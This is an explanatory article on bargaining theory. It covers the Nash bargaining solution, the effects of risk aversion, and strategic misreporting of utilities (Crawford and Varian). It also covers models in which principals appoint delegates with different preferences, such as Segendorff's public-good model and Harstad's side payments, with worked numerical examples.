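# Delegation and preference distortion in bargaining theory: Crawford and Varian, Segendorff, and later work

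## The Nash bargaining solution and why a bargainer's preferences move it

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies parties who can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one to make. For example, a buyer and a seller may both prefer a sale to no sale but want different prices. In the standard treatment, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, the deal depends on what the two negotiators want and on what each gets if talks fail.

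Lawyers, diplomats, union officials and brokers do much of their bargaining on behalf of others. The person, firm or country whose interests are at stake (the principal) sends a negotiator (the delegate), whose preferences may differ from the principal's. The question is whether the principal can gain from that difference. The benchmark for any gain is self-representation, in which the principal bargains in person or sends a delegate with the same preferences.

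The economist Thomas Schelling gave an early, informal answer in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to persuade the seller that $16,000 is the limit. Merely saying so is unconvincing, because the seller knows that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. The buyer does better to make the claim true. Suppose a board of directors authorises a delegate to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A seller who knows this must either take $16,000 or keep the house. The delegate can hold a position that the principal could not, because a principal bargaining in person is always free to give in.

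Schelling describes two ways to get this effect, rigid instructions and a delegate with different incentives. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than the motorist it covers, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. A principal can also hand the matter to someone whose salary depends on carrying out a threat and who bears none of the costs of doing so. Schelling warned that the other side must see the commitment, and that there is no sale if the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000. His essay doesn't provide a way to calculate how much a given delegate would win, which requires a rule that predicts the deal from the bargainers' preferences.

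### Nash's problem and its solution

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) defines a bargaining problem by the feasible deals, the outcome if there is no deal, and a utility function for each bargainer. It leaves out offers, bluffs and deadlines.

Utility is a number that expresses preferences over risky prospects as well as sure ones. The utility of a coin toss between two cars is the average of the two cars' utilities. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, so doubling a utility function or adding a constant to it leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Its shape reflects the person's attitude to risk. Someone with a linear utility function is risk-neutral and finds half a cake as good as a coin toss for all or nothing. Someone whose function is concave, meaning that it flattens as the share grows, is risk-averse and prefers the sure half. With utility √x for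 a share x, even a sure quarter is as good as the toss, since both have utility 0.5.

Each deal then becomes a pair of utilities, one for each bargainer. The pair they receive if talks fail is the disagreement point, (d1, d2). The set of feasible pairs is convex (it has no dents) because the two can always agree to draw lots between deals. Nash also made the strong assumption that each bargainer fully knows the other's tastes, which a bargainer who misreports their preferences exploits.

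Nash then asked what a reasonable solution should look like, and imposed four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the bargainers do not settle on a deal if another feasible deal would make both better off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of either utility function does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the bargainers still choose it.

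Only one rule satisfies all four. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible deal, no worse than disagreement for either side, that maximises

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2),

the product of the two utility gains over the disagreement point.

The proof starts by setting both disagreement utilities to zero and rescaling so that the product of utilities is largest at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because the straight line from such a point to (1, 1) would contain feasible points with a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger symmetric set whose outer edge is the line u1 + u2 = 2. By efficiency and symmetry, the solution for the larger set is (1, 1), and by independence of irrelevant alternatives it is also the solution for the original set.

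In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter small goods such as a book, a pen and a knife. The trade with the largest product of utility gains gives Bill 12 and Jack 5, for a product of 60. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would double the product for every possible trade, so the same trade would still have the largest product. The gains of 12 and 5 therefore don't show that Bill did better than Jack.

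### Dividing one unit

Suppose two people divide one unit of some good, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Player 1 has utility √x for a share x. Player 2 is risk-neutral, with utility equal to the remaining share, 1 − x. The Nash bargaining solution maximises

√x · (1 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − x)/(2√x) = √x, so 1 − x = 2x and x = 1/3. Player 1 receives 1/3 and player 2 receives 2/3. The product of their utilities is about 0.385 at this split, compared with 0.354 at an even split. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, uses the same numbers in an example of a country negotiating its tariff rate with the European Union. If both sides are risk-neutral, or if both have square-root utility, each receives 1/2.

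The pattern is general. Let player 1 have utility (share)^a and player 2 utility (share)^b, with both exponents above 0 and no greater than 1. Maximising x^a(1 − x)^b is the same as maximising its logarithm, a·ln x + b·ln(1 − x). The condition for a maximum is a/x = b/(1 − x), so

player 1's share = a/(a + b).

The example has *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1. A still more risk-averse player 1, with *a* = 1/4, would receive 1/5. The exponent is an elasticity, meaning that when the share grows by 1 per cent, utility grows by about *a* per cent. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, show that for utility functions of any shape, a replacement bargainer wins a larger share than their predecessor exactly when the replacement's elasticity, measured at the old deal, is higher.

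Laboratory subjects only sometimes reach the Nash solution. Crawford's (2013) lecture slides, *Behavioural Economics*, review experiments in which the economist Alvin Roth and collaborators had pairs of subjects divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, typically $5 for one subject and $20 for the other. Since utility is linear in probabilities, the design made everyone risk-neutral in tickets, and Nash's solution is 50–50 whatever the prizes. Almost all pairs agreed on 50–50 when subjects knew only their own prize. When both subjects knew both prizes, agreements moved on average about halfway towards equal expected winnings in money. Between 8 and 33 per cent of negotiations ended with no deal, although the theory predicts that every pair will agree. Ideas of fairness clearly matter too, so the formula is better used to isolate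 the effect of preferences than to forecast any particular negotiation.

### Why risk aversion costs a bargainer

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler generalised the example in 1981. They proved that when the possible deals involve no risk, replacing a bargainer with a more risk-averse one raises the opponent's utility under Nash's solution. One person is more risk-averse than another if the first's utility function is an increasing concave transformation of the second's, as √x is of x. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, infers that a bargainer gains by declaring a less concave function than the true one, a strategy Crawford and Varian had analysed in 1979.

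The usual explanation is fear of breakdown. Suppose the players in the example start from an even split, and either can hold out for one more hundredth of the unit at some risk of losing everything. Player 2 gains from the gamble if the risk is below about 2 per cent, since 0.50/0.51 is roughly 0.98. Player 1's limit is about 1 per cent, because the extra hundredth adds only 1 per cent to a utility of √0.5. Player 1 therefore has more reason to give way. The two limits are equal, at about 1.5 per cent, when player 1 gets 1/3 and player 2 gets 2/3. Equality of the limits is the same condition that maximises the Nash product.

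Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, point out that it is unclear why attitudes to risk should matter in Nash's model, which contains no probability of breakdown and has the bargainers agree on a division with no risk in it. Part of the answer is that a step-by-step model can include the risk. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) let the players take turns making offers under a risk of breakdown. If each refusal ends the talks with probability p, the talks never collapse in equilibrium, but the possibility of collapse determines the terms, because each proposer offers the other exactly what refusing would be worth. With q = 1 − p, the square-root player gets a share of 1/(1 + q + q²) when proposing first and q²/(1 + q + q²) when responding. At p = 10 per cent the shares are 0.369 and 0.299. At 1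 per cent they are 0.337 and 0.330, and both tend to 1/3 as the risk vanishes.

The rest of the objection is valid. In expected utility theory, one utility curve represents both how much a person dislikes risk and how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Volij and Winter used Yaari's dual theory, which separates the two, and found that changes in risk aversion don't affect Nash's solution when both players are risk-averse. How much risk aversion hurts a bargainer therefore depends on the theory of choice as well as on the bargaining.

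The effect of risk aversion can also reverse. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, considered deals that are gambles and might leave a player worse off than no deal. A more risk-averse player may then get better terms, because the other side has to compensate that player for the risk. For example, a risk-averse partner in an oil-drilling venture might hold out for a larger share.

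Rausser and Simon show that the risk aversion that hurts a bargainer under Nash's solution is aversion to gambles that involve breakdown or other bad outcomes. A bargainer can be more risk-averse than another over almost the entire range of outcomes and still win more against every opponent, provided the exception lies at the bottom of the range. Peters (2021), in *Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution*, gives an example in which two risk-neutral players split a unit evenly. Suppose player 1's utility is still x for shares of 1/4 or more but now drops steeply below that, reaching −1 at zero. The solution moves to 1/4 for player 1 and 3/4 for player 2, although player 1 values every share above 1/4 exactly as before. A principal who wants a firm delegate should therefore care about how calmly the delegate faces the prospect of no deal, and much less about the delegate's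 general attitude to risk.

### Moving the disagreement point

The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point as well as on preferences over deals. Raising d1 shrinks player 1's gain from any given deal, and the product is then largest at a deal that gives player 1 more. If player 1 in the 1/3 to 2/3 example would receive 1/8 of a unit from elsewhere if talks fail, maximising (√x − √(1/8))(1 − x) gives x = 1/2. Lowering player 2's disagreement utility also helps player 1. If breakdown would cost player 2 half a unit, so that d2 = −1/2, the product becomes √x(3/2 − x), and player 1 again receives 1/2. William Thomson's *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987) established in general that raising one party's disagreement utility alone raises that party's payoff under the best-known solutions, including, as Bossert notes, Nash's.

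Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish what the parties get during a deadlock, or when some outside event ends the talks, from what a party could get by choosing to walk away. Only the first kind of fallback belongs in the formula as the disagreement point. An option to walk away has no effect unless it is worth more than the Nash payoff. If player 1 could leave at any time and collect 1/8, player 2 could ignore this, because player 1 already expects 1/3 and would not leave. An option worth 0.4 would raise player 1's share only to 0.4. In a wage dispute, the disagreement point is therefore each side's income during the strike, and a worker's outside job offer matters only if it pays more than the likely settlement.

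Bargainers can use threats to choose the disagreement point. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cover this case. Each party first announces what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two announcements together fix the disagreement point. As Binmore and colleagues stress, this works only if the threats are binding. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the party that made it, so after a breakdown that party would rather not do it. Schelling's delegate, whose salary depends on carrying out the threat, is one way to make it binding.

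A negotiator can therefore shift the deal in two ways. The first is to change the utility function used in the bargaining. If a risk-neutral delegate replaces player 1 and both disagreement utilities stay at zero, player 1's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The second is to change the disagreement point, which can also raise the share to 1/2 while player 1 keeps the same square-root preferences. The two are easiest to tell apart when a delegate takes over the talks. The delegate may bring a different utility function while the principal keeps control of what happens after a breakdown, or the delegate may control that as well. Segendorff built a model of delegation on the difference between these two cases in 1998.

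## Misreporting preferences: Crawford and Varian's result and its limits

Nash's formula requires each bargainer's utility function, which nobody can observe. The other side, or an arbitrator applying the formula, has to rely on what the bargainers say and do, and bargainers may have reason to mislead. In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) worked out which preferences a bargainer should claim to have.

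The setting is a distortion game in which each player reports a utility function and the Nash bargaining solution for the two reports determines the deal. Each player judges the deal by their true utility function. If the players are dividing a single good, everybody knows that each wants more of it, so they can lie only about the curvature of their utility functions, which represents their attitude to risk. The game allows only concave reports, including linear ones. Kıbrıs interprets this restriction as common knowledge that the players are risk-averse. Both players get zero if talks fail.

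As Gómez (2003) restates the result in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, reporting risk neutrality is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any other report, whatever the other player reports. Both players therefore report linear utility functions and split the good equally.

### Why the linear report wins

Let player 1 report u and player 2 report v, with u(0) = v(0) = 0. The Nash solution maximises u(x)·v(1 − x), and at the maximum

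u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x).

As x grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the two cross once. Player 1 wants them to cross at the largest possible x, and so wants the left side to be as large as possible at every x.

Concavity sets a ceiling. A concave curve never rises above its tangent, so the tangent at x, followed back to zero, must have a height of at least u(0) = 0. That height is u(x) − x·u′(x), which gives

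u′(x)/u(x) ≤ 1/x.

A linear u reaches the ceiling at every x, so no other concave report can move the crossing further. Player 1 can choose a linear report without knowing anything about player 2.

The same inequality guarantees at least half to a player who reports a linear function. If player 1 does so, player 1's condition becomes 1/x = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x). The right side is at most 1/(1 − x), so x is at least 1/2. When both players report linear functions, each gets exactly half.

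In the running example, where player 1's utility is √x, honest reports led to a split of 1/3 and 2/3. Player 2's true function is already linear, so player 2 cannot gain by lying. Player 1 reports x instead of √x and gets 1/2. Player 1's true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71, and player 2's falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Reporting x^(3/4), a smaller lie, would bring player 1 a share of only 3/7.

Gómez describes this outcome as biased in favour of the more risk-averse player, who has more risk aversion to hide. If both players have square-root utility, each gets 1/2 whether both are honest or both lie. If only one lies, the liar gets 2/3 and the honest player 1/3, so each has an incentive to lie even though neither gains when both do.

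### Several goods

With several goods, a player can also lie about which bundles they prefer. Suppose first that this ranking is public. Yakar Kannai proved in 1977 that each player's dominant strategy is then to report the least concave utility function that represents the known ranking. In an example from Gómez, two players divide one unit each of two goods, and both rank bundles by the product of the two amounts. Player 1's true utility is the fourth root of that product, and player 2's is the square root. The square root is the least concave choice because doubling a bundle doubles the utility. Player 1 therefore reports the square root too, which raises their share of each good from a third to a half.

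If the ranking is private, no single report is best against every report the other player might make. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, still found equilibria whose outcomes match those of a competitive market in which each player starts with half of everything and trades at prices that balance supply and demand.

A linear report assigns a fixed value, like a price, to each unit of each good. Under Nash's solution, a player always gets at least half the utility they report for having everything. If player 2's report is linear, player 2 must therefore receive goods worth at least half the total at the reported values. Player 1 can get goods worth at most the other half, and does best by choosing the bundle they truly prefer within that budget.

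For example, suppose there is one unit of bread and one of wine. Player 1's true utility is bread^(3/8) × wine^(1/8), and player 2's is bread^(1/4) × wine^(3/4). Honest reports would give 3/5 of the bread and 1/7 of the wine to player 1. In Sobel's kind of equilibrium, both players claim to value bread and wine equally, unit for unit. Many divisions then tie, so the players also name a division to break the tie. They name the one that gives player 1 3/4 of the bread and 1/4 of the wine, because each player would buy their share of it at equal prices. Both reports are false, but no other division would make both players better off by their true utilities. Player 1's risk aversion also no longer affects the division, because market demand for sure bundles depends only on how a person ranks them.

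Kıbrıs extended the analysis to parties, such as a firm and a union, who own goods and keep them if talks fail. When the parties report linear utilities, the equilibrium outcomes match those of market trade from these holdings, so a party that brings more valuable goods leaves with more. With more than two parties, the proof assumes that everyone prefers a bundle with some of every good to one that is missing a good. The result holds for any bargaining rule that is efficient and leaves nobody worse off than disagreement, so the choice of rule matters much less than it did with one good.

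Kıbrıs obtained Lindahl allocations under the same condition on preferences for a public good, such as a government project that several interest groups pay for. In a Lindahl allocation, each party faces a personal price per unit, the prices add up to the cost, and everyone wants the same amount at those prices.

These results cover only equilibria in which the reports are linear. Sobel also found others, which an arbitrator could exclude by accepting only linear reports. Sobel's later paper, *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, gives conditions under which the market allocations are the only equilibrium outcomes when players do not randomise their reports. That result applies to a different rule, which scales each player's utility to run from 0 to 1 and maximises the sum.

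### Reports that need not be concave

An arbitrator can refuse to accept a convex utility function, which implies a liking for risk, but in an open negotiation, as Gómez points out, a player who is willing to lie has no reason to stop at claiming risk neutrality and might claim to enjoy risk. Dallas Burtraw showed in 1992, according to Segendorff's *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (1998), that allowing a broader class of reports leads to many equilibria, and Gómez worked out which ones.

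Each player's reported utility can be scaled so that getting nothing has utility 0 and getting everything has utility 1. Nash's solution gives each player a reported utility of at least 1/2, so a report acts as a demand for at least the share at which reported utility reaches 1/2. If player 2's reported utility reaches 1/2 only at a share of 3/4, Nash's solution must give player 2 at least 3/4. A concave function reaches 1/2 at a share of 1/2 or less, so a player limited to concave reports cannot demand more than half. Without that limit, a player can demand any share, and there is no longer a dominant strategy.

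Some pairs of reports are incompatible and produce a non-convex set of utility pairs, to which Nash's solution does not apply. This always happens when the two demands add up to more than the whole. In such cases, Gómez's rule gives everything to the winner of a coin toss.

In the equilibria that end in a deal, the two demands add up to exactly 1 and neither player prefers the coin toss. The toss gives each player a true utility of 1/2, which player 1 would also get from a sure share of 1/4 and player 2 from a sure share of 1/2. Player 1 can therefore end up with any share from 1/4 to 1/2. Player 1's share was 1/3 under honest bargaining, which is within this range, and 1/2 in the concave distortion game, which is the top of the range.

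To construct the other end, let player 1 truthfully report √x, and let player 2 claim the convex utility 1 − √(1 − s) for a share s. When player 1 gets x, player 2's claimed utility is 1 − √x. The product √x(1 − √x) is largest when √x = 1/2, so player 1 gets 1/4. Player 1 cannot do better with another report, because player 2 would still demand 3/4 and the coin toss is no better for player 1 than a sure 1/4.

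The order of moves now matters. If player 2 can commit first to demanding 3/4, or slightly less, player 1's best response is to accept the rest. If player 1 commits first to demanding half, player 2's best response is to accept the other half. The first mover is in the same position as Schelling's house buyer, but commits to a utility function instead of a price limit. With only concave reports, moving first gains nothing, because each player's best report is the same whatever the other does.

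Both players can also demand too much. If player 1 demands half and player 2 demands three quarters, the coin toss follows, and neither can do better by lowering only their own demand. Both would have preferred the honest split of 1/3 and 2/3.

The range of outcomes depends on the coin toss, but the existence of large demands does not. If incompatible reports meant no deal and zero for both, the same reasoning would make every division of the unit an equilibrium. If an arbitrator instead imposed a sure half each, neither player would accept less than half, and equal division would be the only outcome left. The coin toss also penalizes the risk-averse player more heavily, so the range extends below 1/2 for player 1 and never above it.

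The toss has some basis in Nash's theory. Volij and Winter note that when two risk-lovers can agree on lotteries, Nash's solution gives each an even chance of winning everything. Gómez applies the toss more widely, to every set with a dent, including some for which Nash's solution would be a different deal if the players could agree on lotteries.

### When it pays to look more risk-averse

Crawford and Varian's recommendation depends on the rule that risk aversion hurts a bargainer. Roth and Rothblum showed that this rule can fail when a deal might leave a player worse off than no deal. The player then gains by overstating risk aversion instead of understating it. Suppose two risk-neutral players agree that player 1 will run a venture and gain or lose 2 with equal probability. Player 2 gains 2 from the venture and pays player 1 a fee. If player 1 reports risk neutrality truthfully, the Nash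 solution maximises fee × (2 − fee), and the fee is 1. If player 1 instead reports the risk-averse utility function 1 − e^(−w), where w is the net gain, the fee rises to about 1.64.

The rule can hold even when the deal itself is risky. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, had pairs of students negotiate a fixed payment to one of them from an uncertain sum that averaged €20, with the other student getting whatever remained. The students who bore the risk won a premium that grew with the risk, but at any given level of risk, a more risk-averse student got worse terms. In theory, too, a student who bears the risk would gain nothing by posing as more risk-averse, because failing to agree paid both students zero, which was the worst outcome. Disagreements rose from 4 per cent of negotiations over a sure €20 to nearly 20 per cent in the riskiest case.

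Under the dual theory that Volij and Winter used, the rule reverses if both players appear to be risk-lovers, so a player gets a larger share by looking more risk-averse.

The rule can also fail when bargainers don't know each other's attitude to risk. In Osborne's *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, two people each demand the same share, larger than half, and lose output until one concedes. They choose only when to concede, and more risk-averse people concede earlier. But when the two sides come from separate groups, greater risk aversion in one group leaves some members of the other group worse off and none better off.

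This happens because the equilibrium is random, and people in each group are willing to wait only if the other side concedes at the right rate. If group 2 becomes more risk-averse, its members need a better chance of an early concession to keep waiting, so group 1 concedes earlier on average in equilibrium. Osborne also considers a version in which people choose between a low and a high opening demand. If risk-averse people chose the low demand and bolder people the high one, a bold person would gain by making the low demand and passing for risk-averse.

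The reversal does not always hold, since the usual rule returns when both bargainers come from a single group. A player following Crawford and Varian's recommendation would therefore need to know that breakdown is the main risk and that the other side will respond to a show of boldness by giving way.

### From false reports to real delegates

The calculations in the distortion game are the same whether a player misreports a utility function or sends a delegate who actually has it. In the running example, player 1 gets 1/2 either by claiming to be risk-neutral or by sending a risk-neutral delegate. Applied to delegation, Crawford and Varian's theorem implies that a player whose candidates are all risk-averse or risk-neutral should choose a risk-neutral one.

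Burtraw (1993), in *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation*, treated reports as instructions that principals pass imperfectly to their delegates. Numerical calculations gave a single equilibrium, in which the delegates sometimes fail to agree and a procedure such as arbitration settles the dispute. As the errors in the instructions became small, this equilibrium approached one of the many that exist when instructions are perfect. Imprecise instructions can therefore determine which equilibrium occurs, though they also cause some talks to fail.

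A delegate actually has the preferences that a misreporting player only claims to have. Claiming to be risk-neutral does not make the square-root player more willing to risk a breakdown, and an opponent who holds out may expose the bluff. A risk-neutral delegate would accept the greater risk. But a player who lies can report any utility function, while a principal has to find a delegate who has the right one and let the other side see it.

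Crawford and Varian, Sobel, and Burtraw all fixed the disagreement utilities at zero, so in their models preferences affect only the division. Segendorff dropped that assumption and found that principals may then choose delegates with more concave utility functions than their own.

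## Appointing a delegate with different preferences: Segendorff and later models

When both sides can appoint delegates, each principal has to choose with the other's choice in mind. Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, modelled this in two stages, with the principals picking their delegates at the same time and the delegates then bargaining. The delegates divide two private goods by Nash's solution, and both get zero utility if talks fail. Jones's leading case has one interior equilibrium, and unless the principals have identical tastes, both send someone whose tastes differ from their own. One principal may gain at the other's expense, but they can never both gain, and often both lose.

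Delegation cannot make both principals better off, because they would reach an efficient deal if they bargained in person, and no other deal is better for both than an efficient one. It can leave both worse off, because the delegates' deal is efficient according to the delegates' own preferences, which differ from the principals'.

### Segendorff's two countries

Jones fixed the breakdown payoffs at zero, so a principal's choice of delegate could not affect them. In *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining*, Segendorff made the breakdown outcome depend on decisions that somebody has to take. Two countries each have one unit of resources. Each puts a share x into a public good that benefits both countries, such as cutting carbon emissions, and spends the rest on a private good such as its own health care. A citizen's utility is

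θ ln(1 − x_own) + x1 + x2,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the citizen's taste for the private good. Left alone, this citizen would choose a contribution of 1 − θ, whatever the other country did.

Under autarky, each principal chooses that ideal contribution. Both contribute too little because neither counts the benefit to the other country. If both principals have θ = 0.2, each contributes 0.8 and gets a payoff of 1.2781.

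Bargaining can improve on this. Each principal appoints a citizen as delegate, and the two delegates agree on both contributions by Nash's solution. Delegates receive a fixed wage, so they care about the outcome only as citizens do. Setting the derivatives of the Nash product to zero shows that every deal they reach satisfies

(1 − x1)/θ1 + (1 − x2)/θ2 = 1,

where θ1 and θ2 are the delegates' tastes. Since a delegate's ideal amount of the private good is θ, each fraction is the part of that ideal amount which the delegate's country keeps. Under autarky each country keeps all of it. In a deal the two fractions add up to one, so the delegates are again dividing a single unit. If both principals with θ = 0.2 represent themselves, each keeps half the ideal amount, contributes 0.9 and gets 1.3395.

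### Weak delegation

Under weak delegation, the principals take over if talks fail, and each contributes their own ideal amount. The breakdown outcome is therefore autarky, whoever the delegates are.

Each principal must do better than autarky in equilibrium, because a principal can always bargain in person and would then never accept a deal worse than the breakdown outcome. But both principals bargaining in person is not an equilibrium. A deal between them requires each country to contribute more than its principal's ideal amount, and a delegate with a higher θ will agree to contribute less.

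Suppose principal 1 alone sends a delegate with θ = 0.28, while principal 2 bargains in person. The model implies that country 1 then contributes about 0.870 and country 2 about 0.893. Both contributions have fallen from 0.9, but country 1 saves enough on its contribution to raise its principal's payoff from 1.340 to 1.355. Principal 2's payoff drops to 1.316. When both principals delegate, each sends someone with θ = 0.28, each country contributes 0.86, and each principal gets 1.3268.

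That outcome is better for both principals than autarky but worse than bargaining in person. If the principals are unequal, one might gain compared with both bargaining in person, but at least one must lose, for the same reason as in Jones's model.

### Strong delegation

Under strong delegation, the delegate also decides what the country contributes if talks fail. This works only if the principal cannot reverse the delegate's decision. Segendorff gives the example of a president whose decision the population could reverse only through mass demonstrations and a political crisis.

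A principal can now use the choice of delegate as a threat. If principal 1 sends a delegate with θ = 0.5, country 1 will contribute only 0.5 after a breakdown instead of 0.8. If principal 2 has θ = 0.2 and bargains in person, this smaller contribution lowers principal 2's breakdown payoff from 1.278 to 0.978, so principal 2 will accept much worse terms to avoid a breakdown.

Segendorff describes three effects of switching to a delegate with a slightly higher θ:

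- Threat: the new delegate would contribute less after a breakdown, so the other side's delegate has more to fear from one and accepts a worse deal.
- Taste: the new delegate values an extra unit of the private good more highly, so efficient deals involve smaller contributions.
- Concavity: the new delegate's utility function is more concave, which is a disadvantage in bargaining.

The threat and the change in taste together outweigh the disadvantage of concavity. Segendorff proves that when a principal appoints a delegate with a higher θ, their own country contributes less and the other country contributes more. Every principal therefore wants a delegate who cares less about the public good than they do.

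These delegates have more concave utility functions than their principals, since θ ln(1 − x) is more concave when θ is larger. Crawford and Varian's theorem gave the opposite result, a linear function, but preferences in their one-good game could differ only in curvature. In Segendorff's model, the delegate's taste also determines which contribution the delegate wants and, under strong delegation, how bad a breakdown would be for the other side. Delegates in the weak case above also have more concave utility functions than their principals. They pose no threat, but the saving on the country's own contribution is enough to make them worth sending.

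Segendorff's figures for two principals with θ = 0.2 are as follows.

| Arrangement | Delegates' θ | Each country's contribution | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual self-representation | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| Autarky | none | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Strong delegation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Under strong delegation, the principals would have been better off with no negotiations. The ranking is the same for both principals when one has θ = 0.3 and the other 0.2.

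Segendorff compares this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defect. The payoffs fit this pattern. If only principal 1 sends a delegate with θ = 0.5, country 1 contributes about 0.69 and country 2 about 0.92, by calculation from the model. Principal 1 gets 1.380, more than the 1.340 from mutual self-representation, and principal 2 gets 1.099. Principal 2 can raise its payoff to 1.223 by sending a similar delegate, which lowers principal 1's payoff. The comparison is slightly loose because the best delegate to send depends on whom the other side sends, but bargaining in person is never the best reply.

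### When strong delegation is better than autarky

Strong delegation is worse than autarky for both principals if the equilibrium is pure and interior, because both countries then contribute less than under autarky. An equilibrium is pure if neither principal chooses a delegate at random, and interior if neither delegate is at the limit of θ = 1. In such an equilibrium, each country contributes less than its own principal's ideal amount. The principal accepts this because a more generous delegate would lead the other country to contribute less.

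The result can fail when principals care little for the public good. Suppose both have θ = 0.9. Each would like a delegate with a much higher θ, but no citizen has one above 1, so both appoint delegates with θ = 1. The delegates agree on contributions of 0.5 each. Calculating from the model gives each principal a payoff of about 0.376, compared with 0.105 under autarky and 0.381 when both represent themselves. Delegation lowers their payoffs only slightly because they have little room to exaggerate their preferences.

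For identical principals, the same calculation gives each delegate a θ about two and a half times the principal's, up to the limit of 1, which the delegates reach when the principals' θ is roughly 0.4. Autarky remains better until the principals' θ reaches 0.5. Segendorff gives an example between these two values, with principals at 0.45. Their delegates are at 1 and agree on contributions of 0.5, less than the 0.55 that each country would contribute under autarky.

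When principals have different values of θ, delegation can benefit one and hurt the other. For example, principals with θ = 0.3 and θ = 0.9 send delegates at 0.7 and 1. The principal at 0.3 then gets about 0.79, up from 0.65 under mutual self-representation. The principal at 0.9 gets about 0.59, which is below both the 0.82 from mutual self-representation and the 0.71 from autarky. The principal with more room to exaggerate gains, much as the more risk-averse player did in the distortion game.

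### Choosing how much power to give

Strong delegation does so much damage that the principals might be expected to keep control of what happens after a breakdown. In Segendorff's companion paper, *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, each principal picks a delegate and also sets the delegate's power, a number from 0 to 1. After a breakdown, the country contributes the principal's ideal amount if the power is 0, the delegate's ideal amount if it is 1, and a weighted average of the two if it is in between.

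In equilibrium both principals give their delegates all the power. If a principal chose a delegate with a higher θ but gave them no power, the deal would require the country to contribute more than the principal would like. Any increase in the delegate's power would lower that contribution and raise the other country's, so the principal gains by granting some. A principal who has granted only partial power could do better by choosing a slightly more moderate delegate and granting more power.

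Each principal would therefore choose strong delegation if free to do so, even where both would prefer a rule against it. Segendorff shows that even if the delegates' power is fixed in advance at any level, as a constitution might do, principals still send delegates who care less for the public good than the principals do. The paper leaves open which political rules could lead both sides to limit their delegates' power.

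*On the strategic use of representative democracy in international agreements* (2006) reaches a similar result with a wider choice of institutions, letting two countries choose strong delegation, weak delegation or a referendum. Each country prefers to bind itself to a "powerful conservative representative", and the resulting losses cancel the gains from cooperating.

### Other public goods

Segendorff chose the logarithmic utility function for simplicity and acknowledged that the results partly depend on it. In models with other functions, principals also want reluctant delegates, but the amount of harm that follows varies by model.

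Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, gives a version in which delegation removes the entire gain from cooperation. Suppose two countries contribute x1 and x2, and each gets x1 + x2 minus a cost of half the square of its own contribution. Acting alone, each contributes 1 and gets 1.5. By agreement, each would contribute 2 and get 2. But each principal can send a delegate who thinks contributing is costlier than it is, and so agrees to only 1. If both do, each country gets 1.5, as it would have without talks. In this version, a reluctant delegate doesn't get the other country to contribute more, so the principal gains only by contributing less.

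Loeper (2017), in *Cross-border externalities and cooperation among representative democracies*, found that when voters choose policymakers strategically, the effect of cooperation between those policymakers on the supply of a public good depends on the curvature of demand for the good. Cooperation increases supply if demand is more convex than a curve on which a 1 per cent fall in price raises the quantity demanded by 1 per cent. Otherwise, the effect of voters choosing less generous policymakers outweighs the benefit of cooperating.

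Arvaniti and Habla (2021) reached a less pessimistic result for climate policy. *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets* applies strong delegation to two countries that negotiate how many emission permits to issue and how to share them. Each government sends a delegate who cares less about climate damage than it does. Total emissions are still lower than without cooperation, but one government may end up worse off than if it had not negotiated. In the model, carbon markets between any two of China, the European Union and the United States would leave one side worse off, whereas agreements with non-tradable caps would benefit both.

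When permits can be traded, the country that sells them receives money from the other, so governments compete for that payment by appointing delegates who are even less green.

### Side payments

Economists usually expect side payments to help negotiations. If a project benefits one country by 3 and costs another 1, the first can compensate the second so that both gain. Harstad (2008) shows in *Do Side Payments Help?* that the prospect of payment also changes whom the principals send to negotiate.

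Suppose several countries must agree unanimously on a single project. The delegates share the surplus equally through side payments, so a delegate who values the project less receives more compensation, or pays less. A principal who wants the project therefore gains by sending someone lukewarm about it. But the delegates may all be so lukewarm that they reject a project worth having. Without side payments, principals facing a yes-or-no decision have no reason to do this, so they send delegates who share their views.

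Harstad's handbook chapter gives a formula for the size of the effect. Let n countries value the project at v0 on average, and let each also bear an uncertain cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere from −σ to σ and which everyone learns after appointing delegates. Each principal then sends a delegate who values the project less than they do by

(1 − 1/n)(v0 + σ).

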